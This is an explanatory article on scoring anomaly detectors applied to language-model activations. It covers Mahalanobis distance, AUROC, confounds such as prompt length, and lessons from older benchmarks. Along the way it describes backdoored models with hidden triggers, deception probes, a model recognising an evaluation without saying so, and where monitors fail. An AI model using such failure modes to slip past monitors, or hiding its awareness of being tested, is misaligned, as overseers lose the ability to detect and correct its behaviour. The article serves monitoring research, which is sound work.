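# Testing anomaly detectors on language-model activations against simple baselines

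## What does an anomaly detector on a model's activations do, and how is it scored?

A large language model continues a prompt by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text, picking one, and repeating. Along the way it produces millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. An anomaly detector is a statistical rule that scores how unusual some of these activations are compared with those the same model produces on ordinary inputs. The people who build such detectors hope that a high score will indicate misbehaviour, such as the model acting on a hidden trigger, a faulty rule or a harmful aim.

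These detectors belong to the wider field of AI monitoring. In its *Technical primer* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody yet understands their limits well.

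### The numbers inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a starting vector, or list of numbers, for each one. In some mid-sized models the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, often thirty or more. Each layer takes the current vector for every token and computes something to add to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Another part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. Each neuron in the MLP adds one fixed vector, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires on the input (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

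Researchers call the running vector for each token the residual stream. If h(ℓ) stands for a token's vector after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + whatever layer ℓ adds.

Here, an activation is the vector at one layer for one token. A 100-token prompt in a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, and these probabilities are the only visible output.

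A model's activations can contain information that an overseer would want but that doesn't appear in the model's output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic, where they work, used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases, the descriptions suggested that the model had identified the exchange as a test, though its reply didn't mention this.

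Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a 3 December post from the Anthropic team that studies the insides of models, that inspecting activations is becoming more urgent because reading outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

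### From trusted examples to an alarm

Building a detector starts with a trusted set, a collection of examples on which the model behaves normally as far as anyone can establish. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) points out that the builder has to trust the processing behind the model's answers as well as the answers themselves, since a model can reach a right answer in a wrong way. Such a set may be hard to find, but it doesn't have to be perfect. The paper's detector got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted examples secretly contained the trigger it was meant to find.

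The builder then runs the model on the trusted set, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fits a description of normal activations to them. The simplest description is an average, and a new input's score is the distance between its activation and that average. Mahalanobis distance, the standard simple method in this field, also scales each direction according to how much the trusted examples vary along it. One detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) re-expresses each activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and sorts the trusted examples into clusters. It then measures how far a new input lies from the nearest cluster's centre on the features that fire most often. Each of these methods produces a function s(x) that should take large values on atypical inputs x.

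The detector flags every input whose score s(x) is above a threshold τ. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing τ to give a tolerable rate of false alarms on trusted data, for example 5%. With 1,000 trusted examples held back from the fitting, τ would be the score that only 50 of them exceed. Reusing the examples from the fitting would make normal inputs look more typical than they are. Neither fitting the detector nor choosing τ requires examples of misbehaviour. However, the rate of false alarms can be quite different from 5% if later users write about different things or in a different style from the trusted data.

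A probe also reads activations, but unlike an anomaly detector, it is a small classifier trained on labelled examples of both normal and bad behaviour. Good labels help. For example, the neurons that Shone and Dunlap picked out without labelled training data usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels. The argument for anomaly detection is that labels can't cover every harm. Chen and colleagues note that new attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing, and a classifier trained on earlier unsafe examples may generalize poorly to them. An anomaly detector isn't biased towards known harms, but it has no information about which departures from normal are harmful, so a harmless change of topic may raise the score as much as a hidden trigger does.

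### The diamond in the vault

Much of this work goes back to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano published in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit research group he founded. ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally. Christiano proposed a detector that would do more than measure distance from an average.

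Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a machine-learning system that predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. The system sometimes predicts pictures of a diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, and sometimes predicts the same pictures because a robber will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake, so nobody can tell these cases apart from the predicted pictures.

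The proposal is to look at how the model arrives at its prediction. The first step is to gather cases in which the diamond really does stay put and find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, for why it predicts a steady image. In Christiano's illustration, the explanation is that the cameras keep picking up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. The next step is to check, for each new input, whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps in a perfect-looking fake between two frames of video, the image stays steady but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the usual explanation fails, and that failure is the anomaly.

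More generally, let f(x) be a property of the model's output on input x, such as whether the diamond looks safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted data. For a new input x*, ARC asks how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that make f vary on the trusted data, and how much comes from new ones. Ordinary outlier detection tests only whether x* itself looks odd. The two can give opposite answers, because a model may handle a strange input in its usual way or a normal-looking one in an unusual way.

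In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation", as Christiano acknowledged, and finding one was a large part of its research. The detectors people build look for statistical outliers instead, which is easier. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, state the hypothesis behind this approach, that a network's behaviour on anomalous examples will be a statistical outlier relative to its normal behaviour. This assumption is plausible, but Christiano's argument doesn't guarantee it.

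Even a detector that tracked reasons perfectly would flag some harmless behaviour. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. If the AI later stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. Christiano called this a more severe problem than the occasional false alarm on familiar inputs, and had only tentative ideas for solving it.

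Christiano recommended experimenting with backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model so that a particular trigger sets them off. A backdoored model has two different mechanisms by construction, and the experimenter can check whether each alarm is correct. Backdoors have since become a common test bed, partly because researchers lack better alternatives. Keenan and colleagues remark that models that reason deceptively on their own are hard to obtain.

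### Online and offline detection

Detectors also differ in the data available to build them. In the online setting, the builder has only the trusted data and must judge each new input as it arrives. In the offline setting, the builder also has the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs. Johnston and colleagues compare the online setting to a high-stakes deployment in which the overseer has to catch bad behaviour the first time it occurs. The offline setting suits an overseer who can tolerate some failures and use them to improve the detector gradually.

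Having the batch helps because anomalies may resemble one another. A single odd activation might be noise, but fifty that are odd in the same direction suggest a common cause. Results from Keenan and colleagues show the size of the gain in one case, although their method does not use activations. It makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether the error on a new input rises and falls together with the error on trusted inputs. They rated defences on backdoored image classifiers using a scale where 0.5 means no effect and 1.0 means that the defence blocks the attack completely without reducing accuracy. Their best online version averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the offline version averaged 0.97. Comparing an offline detector with an online baseline is therefore unfair.

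### Scoring a detector by hand

Suppose a detector gives three normal prompts the scores 1, 2 and 4, and three anomalous prompts the scores 3, 5 and 6. The threshold determines which of the anomalous prompts it catches.

| Flag every score above | Normal prompts flagged | False-positive rate | Anomalous prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0 of 3 | 0% | 2 of 3 |
| 3.5 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 2 of 3 |
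| 2.5 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 3 of 3 |
| 1.5 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 3 of 3 |

The false-positive rate is the share of normal examples that the detector flags at a given threshold. Lowering the threshold never reduces this rate or the share of anomalies that the detector catches.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). If every anomalous prompt is paired with every normal one, the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the anomalous prompt has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. There are nine pairs here. The anomalous prompt that scored 3 is higher than the normal prompts that scored 1 and 2 but lower than the one that scored 4, so it adds two pairs to the count. The anomalous prompts that scored 5 and 6 are higher than all three normal prompts, so they add three pairs each. The total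 is 8 out of 9, an AUROC of about 0.89. If the 3 had been a 4, the tie would have raised the total to 8.5 out of 9, or about 0.94.

The ROC curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. In the toy example, its height is 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9, the same figure as before.

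An AUROC of 1.0 means that every anomalous example scored higher than every normal one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank anomalous examples as more ordinary than normal ones. Only the order of the scores matters, so raising the highest score from 6 to 600 would not change the AUROC. The detector can be fitted without anomalous examples, but computing its AUROC requires a labelled set of them. The AUROC measures how well the detector separates that set from a particular set of normal examples, and any difference between the two sets can contribute to the separation.

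Published scores are often close to the maximum. Johnston and colleagues trained models to do sums correctly or by a faulty rule, depending on a name in the prompt. On the addition task with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, a detector that counted previously unseen features of the activations reached an AUROC of 1.000 when they combined its scores across layers. Plain Mahalanobis distance also reached 1.000. Keenan and colleagues tested the same Llama model with a thoroughly trained backdoor and a simple trigger. Their method scored 0.992, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.973.

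The simple method does not always match the new one. With a subtler trigger in a smaller model, its score fell to 0.554, while the new method scored 0.982. Chen and colleagues tested six models on unsafe inputs. A probe trained on labelled unsafe data scored 0.97 to 0.99, the better of their two new detectors 0.79 to 0.94, and Mahalanobis distance 0.76 to 0.91. The new detectors led Mahalanobis distance by only 0.003 on two of the models, but by 0.076 on another.

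Still, the ties for the top score make it hard to credit the more sophisticated detectors. If a rescaled distance from an average already separates the two groups perfectly, a sophisticated detector's perfect score is no evidence that its added complexity helped. Neither score shows which difference between the groups both methods detected.

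## How can a detector score perfectly and still say nothing about misbehaviour?

If every misbehaving prompt in a test is longer than every normal one, a detector that responds only to length scores 1.000. Length is then a confound, a feature that differs between the two groups but is not itself the misbehaviour. A name, a prompt template, a topic or the dataset a prompt came from can also be confounds. EleutherAI, the research group behind the "quirky" models, acknowledges that a detector could score perfectly on the original version of its test by checking for "Alice" or "Bob" in the prompt.

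If a confound and the misbehaviour coincide on every test example, the score can't show which one the detector has found. For example, if the long prompts are exactly the ones that trigger misbehaviour, the labels for length and misbehaviour are identical, so the AUROC for detecting one is also the AUROC for detecting the other. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls complete agreement of this kind in the data used to fit a probe "perfect aliasing", and demonstrates it with a small game. The model learns a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. In ally conversations, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always identical, so a probe fitted on those conversations might track either.

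Jayabahu compared two such probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Both scored perfectly on new ally conversations, so those scores could not distinguish them. On the same set of rival conversations, one probe scored 0.080 at picking out the true bit and the other scored 0.986. The game is artificial, with one-character answers and the bit stated in the prompt, so the result shows that the ambiguity can occur but not how common it is.

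Confounds sometimes inflate the scores of real detectors. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested several anomaly scores on the activations of a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B. To control for length, Saghir sorted the texts into bins of similar length, drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each bin, and recomputed the AUROC. One score fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam, and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), so almost all of its apparent ability to detect anomalies had depended on the difference in length. Another score fell only from 0.890 to 0.828 on spam. The drawback of matching is that it discards texts whose lengths occur in only one group. In one of Saghir's analyses, only 30% of the spam-test inputs remained.

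Other detectors pass such checks. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a probe for claims that rest on dubious methodology, which were systematically shorter than the sound ones. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.81. After the researchers removed the direction in the activations that tracked length, the probe still scored 0.79 on new subject areas, down from 0.92. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026), length, punctuation and digit counts were all close to chance or weakly reversed as predictors, while the detector scored 0.858. A possible confound therefore doesn't invalidate a result, but researchers need to measure its effect.

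### The same argument in numbers

Suppose a detector's scores on normal examples follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and its scores on anomalous examples follow another of the same width, with its centre d standard deviations higher. Draw one example from each group. The difference between their scores is also Gaussian, with mean d and standard deviation √2, so the anomalous example has the higher score with probability

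AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Thompson (2026), in *How Much Data is Enough?*, a paper on biomedical data, gives the same formula for the best linear classifier on many features at once. In that case d is the Mahalanobis distance between the averages of the two groups, and the squares of the separations along independent directions add up.

If a confound separates the groups by d = 6, the AUROC is Φ(4.24), or 0.99999. Adding a real misbehaviour signal with d = 1, independent of the confound, raises the best combined d only to √(36 + 1) = 6.08, which leaves the AUROC at 0.99999. The detector would misrank about 8.5 pairs per million instead of 11. No test of ordinary size could detect that difference. With 100 examples of each kind there are only 10,000 pairs, and the detector would usually score exactly 1.000 with or without the misbehaviour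 signal.

| What the detector responds to | AUROC with the confound in the test | AUROC with the confound removed |
|---|---|---|
| Confound only | 0.99999 | 0.50 |
| Misbehaviour only | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Both, in the best combination for that test | 0.99999 | 0.76 |

The most worrying result is in the middle row, where the detector that responds to misbehaviour and ignores the confound comes last on the confounded test by a wide margin. A researcher choosing a detector with that test would reject the one that works.

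The bottom row applies if the builder refits the detector after removing the confound, or if the confounding feature becomes constant. The detector performs much worse if the feature keeps varying at random in both groups and the builder keeps the old weights. The best weights for the confounded test are 6 for the confound and 1 for the signal. With those weights, the confound now adds only noise, and d drops to 1/√37, or about 0.16. The AUROC is then 0.55, which is close to chance even though the detector still uses a real signal.

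A signal of d = 1 raises the AUROC less when the baseline is already good. It raises an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.76, one of 0.76 to 0.84, and one of 0.95 to 0.963. Medical statisticians meet the same problem when they add a new marker to an established risk model. Enserro and Miller (2025) explain in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* that a statistically significant marker may hardly raise the AUROC, especially if the standard model's AUROC is already large.

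Real activations are not Gaussian, and a misbehaviour signal may well be correlated with the confound. *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024) gives a version of the formula for groups with different spreads, and *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (2026) shows how correlation between two measures changes the best AUROC. With either refinement, AUROC still cannot exceed 1.0.

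### Two conclusions that a tie does not support

A tie at 1.000 between a sophisticated detector and a simple baseline does not prove that the detector is no better than the baseline. Nor does it prove the separate claim that neither of them detects misbehaviour.

The detector may be better than the baseline even when their scores tie. In the table, one detector responds to both misbehaviour and the confound, and the other responds only to the confound, yet their scores match to five decimal places. Alternatively, both may detect misbehaviour. A backdoor might disturb the activations so much that plain distance from the average picks it up, in which case both perfect scores reflect real detection and the simple method is good enough.

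A detector can also beat its rival by tracking the confound more closely. On Saghir's spam test, one score reached 0.919 and another 0.528, but when the texts were of similar length, the first fell to 0.530 and the second rose to 0.805. The difference in length had inflated the first result and hidden how well the second score worked.

To show that a detector adds nothing to the baseline, a researcher needs a test on which the baseline leaves room for improvement. Whether either one detects misbehaviour is a separate question, and answering it requires breaking the link with the confound and checking whether both scores collapse. Johnston and colleagues have some evidence on the first point. Across their datasets and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the detector that counts previously unseen features, and they suggest that most activation-based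 detectors end up drawing the same distinctions. This is a reason to doubt that the more complex detector added much on those tasks, but it doesn't show whether the shared distinction was the faulty rule, the name in the prompt or something else.

### Small tests and many attempts

A perfect score can also come from luck. A detector with d = 2 has a true AUROC of 0.92, but on a test with ten normal and ten anomalous examples, it has about a 9% chance of ranking them all perfectly. If the model has 32 layers, the detector works equally well on each, and the layers give independent results, the chance that at least one layer scores 1.000 is about 95%. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so the real chance is lower, but reporting the best layer's score still biases the result upwards.

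Reporting only the best layer raises the score of even a worthless detector. If the scores from 32 layers were independent noise, the best layer would average an AUROC of roughly 0.69 with 20 examples of each kind, and about 0.56 with 200 of each kind.

The usual remedy is to pick the layer on one set of labelled examples and report the score on another. That requires labelled misbehaviour, which anomaly detection is supposed to do without. Researchers can instead fix a layer in advance or combine the scores from all layers. The choice can change the result considerably. For Mahalanobis distance on modular addition (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) with Llama 3.1 8B, Johnston and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.867 over single layers, 0.964 with the layers' scores combined, and a "best" of 1.000 at layer 10. They also list layer 10 for this detector on other tasks, even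 where the combined score is higher, so they do not seem to have picked a new best layer for each task. Even so, a reader who sees only the 1.000 would not know that single layers averaged 0.867.

For some earlier probes, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the layer where they performed best on a dataset of deceptive role-play, and it states that this gives those probes an advantage.

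Researchers also have to choose which end of the scale counts as anomalous. A detector that scores 0.444 would score 0.556 if someone flipped its sign after seeing the results. Saghir points out that choosing the sign using the test labels measures how separable the groups are and doesn't evaluate the detector as specified. Choosing it using separate labelled data is legitimate but makes the method partly supervised.

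Error bars can show that a test is too small to rank detectors, but the standard way of computing them fails when a score is perfect. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared detectors of hallucinations (confident false answers) on 200 trivia questions. The two models answered so few correctly that each AUROC rested on only 5 to 12 correct answers, and the 95% confidence intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. On one model, a crude word-overlap baseline scored highest, at 0.836 against 0.723 for the best purpose-built detector, but the test was too small to show which was better. The standard method for computing such intervals, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the test examples and recomputes the score each time. If the original examples are perfectly separated, giving an AUROC of 1.000, every resample is too, and the interval has zero width. As Jayabahu notes, a perfect ranking of the examples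 tested doesn't mean there is no uncertainty about new ones.

### Two earlier cases

Research on finding anomalies in time series, such as server traffic or spacecraft telemetry, has had the same problem. Deep-learning papers were reporting steady gains on the standard benchmarks. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020), Wu and Keogh tried single lines of code that flag a point when it differs too much from the previous one, with a threshold that is either fixed or based on recent changes. These lines solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark, or 86.1%.

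They tuned the settings separately for each series, so the figure overstates how well one line of code would do as an automatic detector. But their point was that the benchmark doesn't require thousands of lines of code if one line can separate its anomalies at all.

Wu and Keogh give the analogy of a neural network that distinguishes two species of mosquito with 97.8% accuracy. Suppose someone then classifies the same photographs perfectly with one line of code. People would suspect that one species had been saved as JPEG files and the other as GIFs, rather than credit the code with any insight into entomology. They would also trust the network somewhat less until its developers converted all the files to one format and tested it again. Wu and Keogh grant that the network might still be doing something useful, and they say the same of the anomaly detectors.

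The Yahoo data also contained wrong labels, so a perfect score would have been suspicious, and decades-old methods could already score 0.9. Wu and Keogh concluded that "there is simply no level of performance" on these datasets that would suggest a new algorithm was useful. They urged the field to abandon the datasets and released a replacement, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive, which deliberately includes a few easy series. Five years later, *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) repeated their concerns about the old benchmarks but noted that the archive covers only series with a single variable. Reliable, difficult data for series with several variables was still very scarce.

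The other case is closer to language models. A membership-inference attack tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data, for example to prove a copyright violation. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" attacks that never use the model. These attacks beat the best published results on all eight datasets the paper examined.

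In WikiMIA, one of these datasets, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. The best published attack caught 43.2% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. Checking whether a page mentioned dates from 2023 or later caught 52.3%, and a classifier that counts words caught 94.7%. Another dataset used old books from Project Gutenberg, matched by publication date. But the website had changed the format of its prefaces in the meantime, including changing link endings from ".htm" to ".html". A blind attack using small differences like these caught 55.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 18.8% for the best real attack.

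Attempts to remove such differences afterwards rarely worked well. A third dataset was filtered until members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. Das and colleagues found that outliers still distinguished the two groups, because stray Russian letters and other unusual characters appeared almost only among the members.

A blind attack's success doesn't show whether the published attacks also extract something from the model. Das and colleagues are similarly cautious at one point, writing that they "cannot rule out" that the attacks rely on features of the data. Other groups working at the same time provided more direct evidence by removing the time gap, after which some attacks failed. Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models trained on a random part of a larger dataset, with the rest as non-members, so that a blind attack can do no better than chance.

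That remedy only partly applies to anomaly detection. A researcher can randomly choose which documents go into the training data without changing their text, but a backdoor's trigger has to be somewhere in the input. A classifier that sees only the text may therefore succeed even on a sound test, though its success would still show that the activations weren't needed to get that score.

### When a confound is worth detecting

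The best reply to all this is that a monitor exists to catch danger, and if danger in deployment always comes with some telltale feature, a detector that responds to the feature will catch it. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) defends its score on similar grounds. The score rises with the length of an answer, and some of the text generators in the test write longer answers than others. The paper counts length as a legitimate signal because the method has no information about which generators those are. It also reports that removing the effect of length changed the AUROC for single answers by at most 0.01, except in one comparison, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

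*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses the length of a model's output to predict whether its answer is right, with an AUROC of up to 0.965 on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition.

Whether this works elsewhere depends on how closely the feature and the danger go together there. Suppose a share p of harmful prompts and a share q of harmless prompts contain the feature, and the detector responds to nothing else. Its AUROC is then

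1/2 + (p − q)/2.

In a badly confounded test, every harmful prompt contains the feature the detector picks up and no harmless prompt does, so the AUROC is 1.0. If 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones contain the feature in deployment, the AUROC is 0.90 and the detector is worth having. If the shares are 30% and 20%, the AUROC is 0.55.

These shares can change with ordinary changes of setting. Output length scored at least 0.757 on every open-ended mathematics test in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, but as low as 0.521 on multiple-choice questions. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, tried existing deception probes on text that was false without any intent to deceive, such as sarcasm, a model playing a medieval peasant, or a deceptive line it had been asked to recite or translate. The probes often had high false-alarm rates, although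 they had scored well on earlier tests, where falsehood and deception mostly occurred together.

So the reply holds when someone has checked the link between feature and danger on deployment data, and nobody has both the motive and the means to break that link. For example, a spam filter that relies on length fails once spammers learn to write shorter messages. The reply is weakest for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, because there are no examples on which to measure p.

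Even where the reply succeeds, it supports detecting the feature by the simplest method available. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, counting words like "maybe" and "wait", which seems to measure doubt, predicted one model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.807. With the effect of length removed, the AUROC was 0.474, so counting tokens would have provided the same signal.

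## How does Mahalanobis distance work, and what does it pick up?

P. C. Mahalanobis introduced this distance in 1936, after working on how to compare skulls by their measurements. It measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, relative to how much the group varies in that direction. For a single measurement, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

Suppose each normal example consists of two unrelated measurements that average zero, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The point (10, 0) is one standard deviation from the centre, so its Mahalanobis distance D is 1. The point (0, 5) is five standard deviations away, so D = 5, although it is half as far from the centre in ordinary distance.

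The distance also accounts for correlation. If both measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) fits that pattern and has D ≈ 1.03, while (1, −1) has D ≈ 4.5 because one measurement is high when the other is low, even though neither value is unusual on its own.

The general formula is

D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

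Here x is the new activation and μ is the average of the trusted ones. Σ is their covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each number on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of numbers elsewhere. It is easier to see what the formula does after switching to principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the trusted data vary along them. If x lies a distance lᵢ from μ along direction i, and the trusted data have variance λᵢ there, then

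D² = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d,

where d is the number of dimensions. A given displacement therefore counts for more in a direction where normal examples hardly vary.

### From one layer to many

To use the distance on one layer, the builder takes one vector from each trusted prompt, usually the activation of the last token or an average over all tokens. The average of these vectors is μ. To compute Σ, the builder subtracts μ from every vector, multiplies each pair of entries within a vector, and averages the products over the prompts. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 16.8 million entries, but the builder inverts it only once. Scoring a new prompt then takes one subtraction and one multiplication by a stored matrix. D and D² give the same AUROC because they rank the examples in the same order.

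Repeating this at every layer gives perhaps 32 scores per prompt, and the simplest way to combine them is to average them. For Gaussian data, D² has mean d at every layer, so a layer doesn't dominate just because its activations are larger. Real scores vary more at some layers than at others, so it helps to standardise them before averaging, using each layer's mean and standard deviation on trusted prompts.

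*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the layer scores as a vector and computes a second Mahalanobis distance on it. A signal spread over several correlated layers can then produce a high total score even if no single layer's score is very unusual.

An older method, from Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018), takes a weighted sum of the layers' scores. Choosing the weights requires out-of-distribution examples. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) omits this step for that reason, and cites evidence that such tuning biases a detector towards the anomalies it was tuned on.

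### What stands out in 4,096 dimensions

If normal activations are Gaussian and the detector uses their exact mean and covariance, the squared displacement along each principal component, divided by that component's variance, has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. D² is the sum of 4,096 such terms, so for normal examples it averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90. To be detected, an anomaly has to change D² noticeably relative to that random variation.

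| How the anomalous examples differ | Average rise in D² | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance | AUROC of the best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 5 standard deviations in one direction | 25 | 0.58 | 0.9998 |
| Shift of 0.2 standard deviations in every direction | 164 | 0.90 | 1.0000 |
| Same average, but 5% more spread in every direction | 420 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

A probe trained on labelled examples would easily detect the shift in the first row. Mahalanobis distance barely detects it, because a rise of 25 is small compared with random variation of 90. With 100 dimensions instead of 4,096, the same shift would give an AUROC of about 0.87. In the second row, no single direction looks unusual, but the 4,096 contributions of 0.04 add up to a rise of about 160.

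A shift in one direction would also add 164 if it were 12.8 standard deviations long, so the distance doesn't penalise narrow signals. But a change of topic, language or format probably alters many features of the activations at once, and these small changes add up, while a hidden trigger or a faulty rule might alter only a few features. If so, Mahalanobis distance will tend to be larger for the harmless change than for the dangerous one.

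If the anomalous examples in the third row had 5% *less* spread than the normal ones, the AUROC would be about 0.0005, because nearly all of them would lie closer to the centre than normal examples do. A batch of near-identical malicious prompts could have this smaller spread.

Johnston and colleagues found a pattern in their quirky models that fits this arithmetic. They divided the squared distance between the average normal and average anomalous activations by the total variance. Mahalanobis distance never performed well when this ratio was below 0.01, and rarely performed badly when it was above 0.1. If all directions have equal variance, the ratio is about 0.006 for the narrow shift in the table and 0.04 for the broad one.

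### When the assumptions fail

D² ranks points by how improbable they are only if the data are Gaussian. Suppose half of the trusted prompts are code and half are poetry, and their activations form two clusters, at −10 and +10 along some direction. The average is 0, so an activation there gets the lowest possible score, even though none of the trusted prompts have activations near 0.

Most research on such failures uses image classifiers. The usual version of the method for these classifiers computes a mean for each class of image, such as each breed of dog, and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. An image's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

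*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two image models of similar quality. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, Mahalanobis distance missed 31.3% of unfamiliar images on one model and 58.2% on the other. The paper traced the difference to vector lengths. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, all vectors from one class should have nearly the same length. In the worse model, the lengths varied widely and mostly determined the score, so long vectors looked anomalous and short ones looked normal, whether or not the image was familiar. This also explains why the method often fails on plain black images, which produce short vectors. Dividing every vector by its length before fitting improved detection consistently across 44 models.

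Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (OOD means out-of-distribution), agree that the method is unreliable across models but find that no fixed rescaling is best for all of them. They divide each vector by its length raised to a power β, where β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 is Müller and Hein's version. On average across 12 image models and five sets of unfamiliar images, the method missed 37.2% of those images with β = 0, 36.0% with β = 1, and 35.3% when they chose β separately for each model using only normal data.

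They chose β using the product of two quantities: how many directions the data vary in locally, and how steeply the variances fall from the largest principal component to the smallest. Across models, detection was better when this product was lower. Being able to predict from trusted data alone whether a detector will work would be valuable, but the evidence comes entirely from vision models, and language-model activations may behave differently.

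Which directions contain the useful signal also varies from case to case. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied a classifier trained on one set of small photographs and tested on a similar set. Only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated the two sets. The remaining directions added about the same amount to every image's score and obscured the difference. But on one model that Janiak and colleagues tested, detection worked best when it used mainly the directions with the smallest variance.

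### Too few examples

The builder has to estimate the covariance Σ from the trusted set. The deviations of n examples from their average span at most n − 1 dimensions. In any direction perpendicular to all of these deviations, the estimated variance is zero, and the formula divides by zero. With 4,096-dimensional activations, the estimated Σ therefore has no inverse unless the trusted set has at least 4,097 examples.

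Estimating the covariance well takes many more trusted examples than dimensions. *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension* (Gavish, Talmon and colleagues, 2019) notes that the usual estimate is poor when the two numbers are about equal. For Gaussian data with 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 trusted examples, D² for a new normal example averages about 22,700 instead of 4,096, because the estimate greatly understates the variance in some directions.

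One remedy is to keep only the diagonal of Σ, which *Classification Using Global and Local Mahalanobis Distances* (2024) proposes for data with more dimensions than examples. This needs only 4,096 variances, and a variance is zero only if that number never changes. But it ignores correlation. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) would both get D ≈ 1.4, so the distance would no longer show which one breaks the pattern.

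The builder can instead keep only the principal components with the largest variance, say the top 50, and compute the distance along those. But the signal may lie in one of the discarded directions.

Shrinkage keeps all the directions but makes the estimated variances less extreme. The best-known version, which Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published in 2004, replaces the estimate S with

(1 − α)S + αmI,

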